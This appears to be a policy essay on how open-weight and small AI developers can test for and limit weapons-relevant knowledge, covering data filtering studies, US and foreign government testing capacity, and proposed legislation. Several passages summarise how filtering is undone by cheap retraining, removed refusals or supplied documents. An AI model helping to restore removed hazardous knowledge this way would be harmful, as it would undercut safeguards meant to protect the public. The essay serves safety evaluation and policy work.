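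Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is true of a single fact, but a model might help a great deal by combining twenty papers that a novice couldn't follow. An additional safeguard stopped the models from using supplied passages, but it failed once the team also retrained the model.

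The study also used weak models and multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge. It doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model that can infer facts missing from its training data.

### How long does filtering hold?

Restoring the missing knowledge takes little computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker would need a more dangerous collection and the expertise to put it together.

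Newer methods may raise the computing cost of restoring removed knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering it out. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the cost would rise from $50 to about $1,000. Most attackers could still afford that, so the difficulty of finding good data would matter more than the price of computing.

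Removing only part of the material may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained on the full amount of biology data. They found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the reduction.

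Filtering the training data of specialised biology models works at first but is easy to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the AI Security Institute, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only about 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even with the largest model. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't have the trouble finding data that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

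The loss of ability also varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average loss would have overestimated the loss for influenza.

### Who decides what to remove?

An engineer can run a filter on training data, but building the filter takes people who know what is dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* relied on specialists' judgement to filter its training data as well as to test for dangerous knowledge. A language model extracted the filter's search terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP team had collected, and experts had labelled some of the examples used to train the classifier.

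The filter and the test both drew on the same specialists, so the test was unlikely to reveal what they had missed. If they overlooked a dangerous technique, the filter would leave it in and the test wouldn't cover it. The model would then appear ignorant even though it had learned something important. A developer can reduce this problem by testing a filtered model with questions written by different experts.

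SecureBio's *BioTIER* gives a more precise guide to what should be removed from training data. It separates a very narrow set of topics, such as detailed help with getting around the screening of DNA orders, from research methods that have both good and bad uses. It recommends removing only the narrow set and making the rest available to verified scientists. It describes this set as a tiny proportion of biomedical knowledge, whereas the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of all documents. Some of that difference arises because the filter is crude and also discards harmless biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines a finer method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted text often appears in documents that are otherwise useful.

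Small developers have nothing as detailed to borrow for chemistry. For nuclear weapons, the people who know best what to remove from training data can't publish a complete list because of secrecy. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it doesn't help the many small developers who build on someone else's open model.

### Which developers can rely on these substitutes?

A developer well behind the best open models can usually rely on comparing its model with existing ones. Its model should score lower on every relevant test by more than chance could explain, both as released and after someone has removed its refusals. The comparison should include models that run on similar hardware. If a university's 70-billion-parameter model trails an existing model of that size by ten points on several of SecureBio's tests, the university can conclude without a virologist that releasing its model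 would add little risk. Filtering would add little protection, because an attacker could use the stronger, unfiltered model.

A developer whose model is about as good as the best open ones can't rely on comparing it with them. The difference may be too small to measure, and its model may become the reference for the next release. Filtering the training data is most valuable at this level, because attackers have no better unfiltered model to switch to. But the developer still needs experts to check that the filter covers the right subjects and that attackers can't restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model.

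Builders of specialised science models are in the weakest position. A new kind of model may have no public equivalent to compare it with, and anyone who has the data that was filtered out can easily retrain the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may need to control access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. Controlling the data looks promising because their models seldom learned much about a virus family from data on other families, but it works only if the data isn't already public. If the relevant sequences are online, the builder should have biologists test a copy retrained on them before deciding whether to publish the weights.

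## What can governments supply to small developers?

A developer building a new protein model may need biologists it can't afford to hire, and a startup whose model gives a worrying answer about bomb design needs a physicist who is legally barred from helping. Governments employ both kinds of expert and have information about attackers that no developer has. So far, though, the US government has tested models mainly for the largest companies.

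### What a state knows about attackers

Governments can supply cleared scientists and secure buildings, which matter most when testing models for nuclear risk, and threat intelligence, which is useful for every kind of weapon. Without that intelligence, a developer has to guess who might attack, with what, and which step they would fail at. An intelligence agency may know which groups have tried to buy the ingredients for a toxin and where they went wrong.

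*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that AI companies can't judge threats properly without classified data. Hersman and Nelson think the companies concentrate on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglect terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons and explosives. Reflection's testing of Beam fits this description. It included six tests of the model's biology capabilities but only an old multiple-choice quiz for chemistry. Hersman and Nelson also suspect that some big companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data. That is a guess, and cost and competition could explain the retreat just as well.

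They add that governments also lack information, such as the companies' records of suspicious users and a full understanding of the models. They want partnerships in which people with clearances pool what governments and companies know. An open-weight developer would have little to offer such a partnership, because it can't see who uses its model.

Small developers don't need the raw intelligence. Officials could fill in Zhang's six-entry form for the attackers they worry about most and publish the completed forms without saying how they chose the values. A volunteer project would then at least know which attackers to test for. The forms would still reveal something about what the government fears, so officials might want to keep the entries vague.

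### How CAISSI gets its experts

The government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the AI industry's main point of contact for tests of this kind. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

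Many of the specialists work for other parts of the government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback. When the taskforce started in November 2024, it drew on the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI can therefore ask someone at an Energy Department laboratory about weapon design without hiring a weapons physicist.

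All five agreements are with very large companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish some open-weight models, but none of the agreements is with a startup, a university or a volunteer project.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that, before the May agreements, CAISI examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and concluded that it underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Such a test comes too late to stop the release, but it can help the next developer, who needs to know how dangerous existing open models are.

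### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives $15 million and calls even that too small for systematic testing. Either figure is low for this kind of work. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would use about a quarter of the larger budget or more than a third of the smaller one.

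The centre has also lost two directors. The government fired the first within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

Small developers probably lose more than big ones when CAISSI doesn't publish its findings. A company with an agreement gets them privately, but a university can learn only from what CAISSI publishes. If CAISSI found that a popular open model gives real help with a nerve agent, the university would want to know before releasing a stronger model.

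Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. More money would help, but the critics' worry is hard to dismiss because outsiders can't check the results of secret tests.

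Startups can't follow the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models unless they have seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it.

Executive Order 14409 set up classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities, but they don't cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a problem with the order. The director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. For models that meet the standard, the order asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners.

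### The 2024 order for nuclear testing

In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI gave the Energy Department 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risk. It called for both classified and unclassified tests, including some that use Restricted Data, and for the legal and technical means to move models, including open-weight models, into secure facilities. The department had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the National Nuclear Security Administration receiving it, and to test modified copies where appropriate.

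That is close to what an open-weight developer needs. But the 30-day deadline was for a frontier model, so a university's model might have waited a long time.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the memorandum. The Energy Department still describes NNSA as the government's lead for this kind of testing, so NNSA still has the task, but the memorandum's deadlines are now a poor guide to what the department does. The ATOMIC Act would write a similar programme into law, but its spending threshold would exclude nearly every small developer.

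### Britain does research and the EU hires contractors

The UK AI Security Institute has its own specialists in chemical and biological misuse and tests big companies' models before release. If CAISSI gets $10 million, the AP's comparison implies that the UK institute's budget is about $80 million. Two laboratory trials a year would cost less than 5% of that.

The UK AI Security Institute has helped small developers mostly through published research. It worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the data-filtering study, and some of its staff contributed to the later study of filtering in protein models. Any developer can use those results without a clearance or an agreement, but they don't show whether the developer's own model is dangerous.

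The European Union's AI Office buys much of its expertise from contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with enforcing the AI Act, including a contract for assessing CBRN risks. The contractors work for the regulator, so a small developer benefits only if the office shares their tests or findings. The EU's code of practice also says that small and medium-sized companies may contact the AI Office, which "may" provide support or resources, but a startup six weeks from release couldn't count on that help.

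### How many models could CAISSI test?

CAISI signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024 and had done 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 24 a year. With an annual budget of $10 million, that is roughly $400,000 per evaluation. This is an upper limit because the budget also pays for writing standards and other research. Many of the 40 evaluations may have been about hacking or Chinese competition instead of weapons.

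Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models. Testing those 13 models once each would take CAISSI more than six months if it did nothing else. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over two million models by late 2025, most of them copies or small modifications of others. If one in 10,000 deserved an expert test, CAISSI would need more than eight years to test those 200 models.

More money would let the centre do many more evaluations. Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* summarises a June 2026 House proposal that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. If evaluations increased in proportion to funding, the centre could do about 240 a year. But even with ten times the money, the number of people who know how attackers make nerve agents won't grow tenfold within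 a year or two.

### Four ways to supply the testing

Given the capacity figures, a government could not test every model before release. Such testing would catch a small developer's mistakes even if the developer didn't know what to look for, and cleared staff could use secret questions. But the government would also have to test modified copies, including thousands of hobbyists' uploads. Otherwise, anyone could restore a dangerous ability in an approved model and publish the result, as researchers did with the viruses missing from Evo 2. A small developer would also wait behind companies with much stronger models and then receive a verdict that the testers might not be allowed to explain.

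It would be more practical to give expert tests only to models that pass a certain score on a public question set. A threshold at the human experts' average would select nearly every model, since all 13 in Reflection's comparison beat the experts on dangerous pathogens. A narrower rule would require an expert test only when a model sets a new record for open models on one of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. At most four of the 13 models hold a record (barring ties), so CAISSI could test them in about two months.

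Most small developers would then get an answer within a day, without giving anyone their weights. However, developers would have a reason to score badly, because a startup could avoid weeks of waiting by giving its model too little reasoning time. The government would therefore have to rerun the public test itself, which is cheap and takes one engineer. The test would also need parts for chemistry and nuclear physics, because a model that is mediocre at virology could be excellent at one of those.

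Governments could also supply the tests and let developers run them. Hundreds of developers can use a good question set, which costs about as much as one CAISSI evaluation, going by METR's estimate of $0.4 million for VCT. This design reaches the most developers and works the fastest, but it makes the least use of classified information, because anything the government gives a volunteer project has to be unclassified. Officials can partly make up for this by writing substitute questions or lists of warning signs, as NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

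A team without specialists may not know what a score on the shared test means. The government could help without revealing its own questions by testing the leading open models in a secure facility and publishing a sentence about each, such as "no meaningful help to a trained chemist", next to the model's score on the shared test. A university whose model scored lower than one with that finding would have a sensible basis for releasing it. But publishing a finding that a popular model is dangerous would point attackers towards it, so the government might have to warn developers privately instead, which is harder when they are volunteers.

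CAISSI and Scale AI could start by letting small developers submit a model to DualChem, their private chemistry test, and get back a score.

### Paying outside testers

The remaining option is for governments to pay accredited outside testers, which Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues for. Developers currently control what testers examine, how they examine it, and what becomes public. Under Scale's plan, government would choose which risks to test for, outside firms would write and run the tests, and officials with the right expertise would interpret the results. Scale says that this needs no new law or agency, and that the US should be able to assess a new Chinese model within days.

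Scale would be one of the firms paid, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. These interests do not invalidate the argument about who controls the tests, but that argument is also a reason to keep Scale away from tests of Meta's rivals.

Outside testers are probably the most useful help for a team without clearance, at least in biology. SecureBio's specialists work quickly and can explain their findings. A government could pay for a few dozen hours of this testing for each startup whose model passed the screen.

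The shortage of specialists would remain, and other policies are about to make it worse. In September 2026 the heads of the biggest AI companies signed a voluntary pact with Trump that asks them to work with external auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that they can apparently choose the auditors and don't have to publish the findings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. OpenAI and Google can outbid a university for the same few virologists. A government that wants small developers to get tested may have to book specialists' time in advance and reserve some of it for those developers.

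A private firm has the same clearance problems as a startup when it tests for nuclear weapons risk. For hacking benchmarks, the Federation of American Scientists suggests instead using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. This might work better for testing nuclear risk than for hacking, because the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons are also federally funded research centres. These laboratories could act as outside assessors while the government kept the final decision.

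A government with a small budget would do best to provide shared tests for all developers, publish verdicts on the leading open models, and pay for experts to help the few developers whose models set records. Testing every model would use most of the experts' time on models that add nothing to the existing risk.

### What Congress has proposed

Three proposals in Congress would greatly expand the government's role in testing. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues say that all three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

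| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Prior approval of advanced models | Government safety standards |
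| Status | Revised bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act, the only proposal with a Republican sponsor, comes closest to giving developers direct access to government experts. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying the act would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, so the government could stop a release long before it had the evaluators to explain why.

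The FRONTIER Act leaves out most small developers on purpose. *Congress moves at tech pace* sets out the three tiers in the July version of the bill:

- A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- One with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a safety framework and an annual independent audit.
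- One with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must keep a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. About five companies would qualify.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixteenth of the lowest threshold, so a university with such a model would have no obligations to the regulator but would also get no testing. Reflection's computing deals might put it above the middle tier's spending threshold, but it would also have to meet the revenue requirement.

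The bill's supporters present this as a strength. In Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin says it focuses on a handful of companies rather than startups. Sparing startups the paperwork is sensible, and most of their models add little risk. But Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that the regulator may raise the thresholds and mentions no power to lower them. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing to build an equally capable model, so more capable models could fall below the thresholds.

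The July bill also did little to pay for expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill authorised no money and gave the new office no special hiring powers, although the office had 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year.

Money would not solve every problem either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, such as tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. That seems too strong for biology, where SecureBio already has working tests, but about right for chemistry and for nuclear tests outside secret facilities. If a law required a chemical-weapons test next spring, developers would mostly report more scores on existing question sets.

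### Who should be able to stop an open release?

A power to block releases matters more to open-weight developers than to anyone else. A company that runs its own model can release it to a few customers, accept temporary restrictions, or switch off one feature while it argues with the regulator. A developer that publishes weights has none of these options. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier Senate bill from 2025 would have banned the release of covered models, explicitly including open-source ones, unless the developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The fine of at least $1 million a day would quickly bankrupt a volunteer project.

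Open developers have good reasons to worry about requiring government approval for models. Officials will tend to refuse, because they will be blamed for approving a dangerous model, while few people will notice a useful one that was never released. Developers can't challenge classified evidence. Blocking an American model may also make little difference to an attacker who can download a Chinese one. Political control is a practical concern too, since in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users.

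The argument for a government veto is that nobody can undo an open release. Suppose government testers find that a new open model gives a trained chemist real help with a nerve agent, and that no model already public does. A purely voluntary system would let the developer decide whether to release it, though the developer may have spent millions on training and can't see the evidence.

A narrow veto would answer most of the objections. It would apply only to models clearly more capable than any the public can download, which would exempt nearly every university and volunteer project. The government would have a fixed period to act, perhaps the 30 days in the executive order on hacking, after which the developer could go ahead. An assessor with a security clearance from outside the deciding agency, such as a federally funded research centre, would check the evidence on the developer's behalf.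 The developer still wouldn't learn the secret answers, but someone without a stake in the decision would have seen them.
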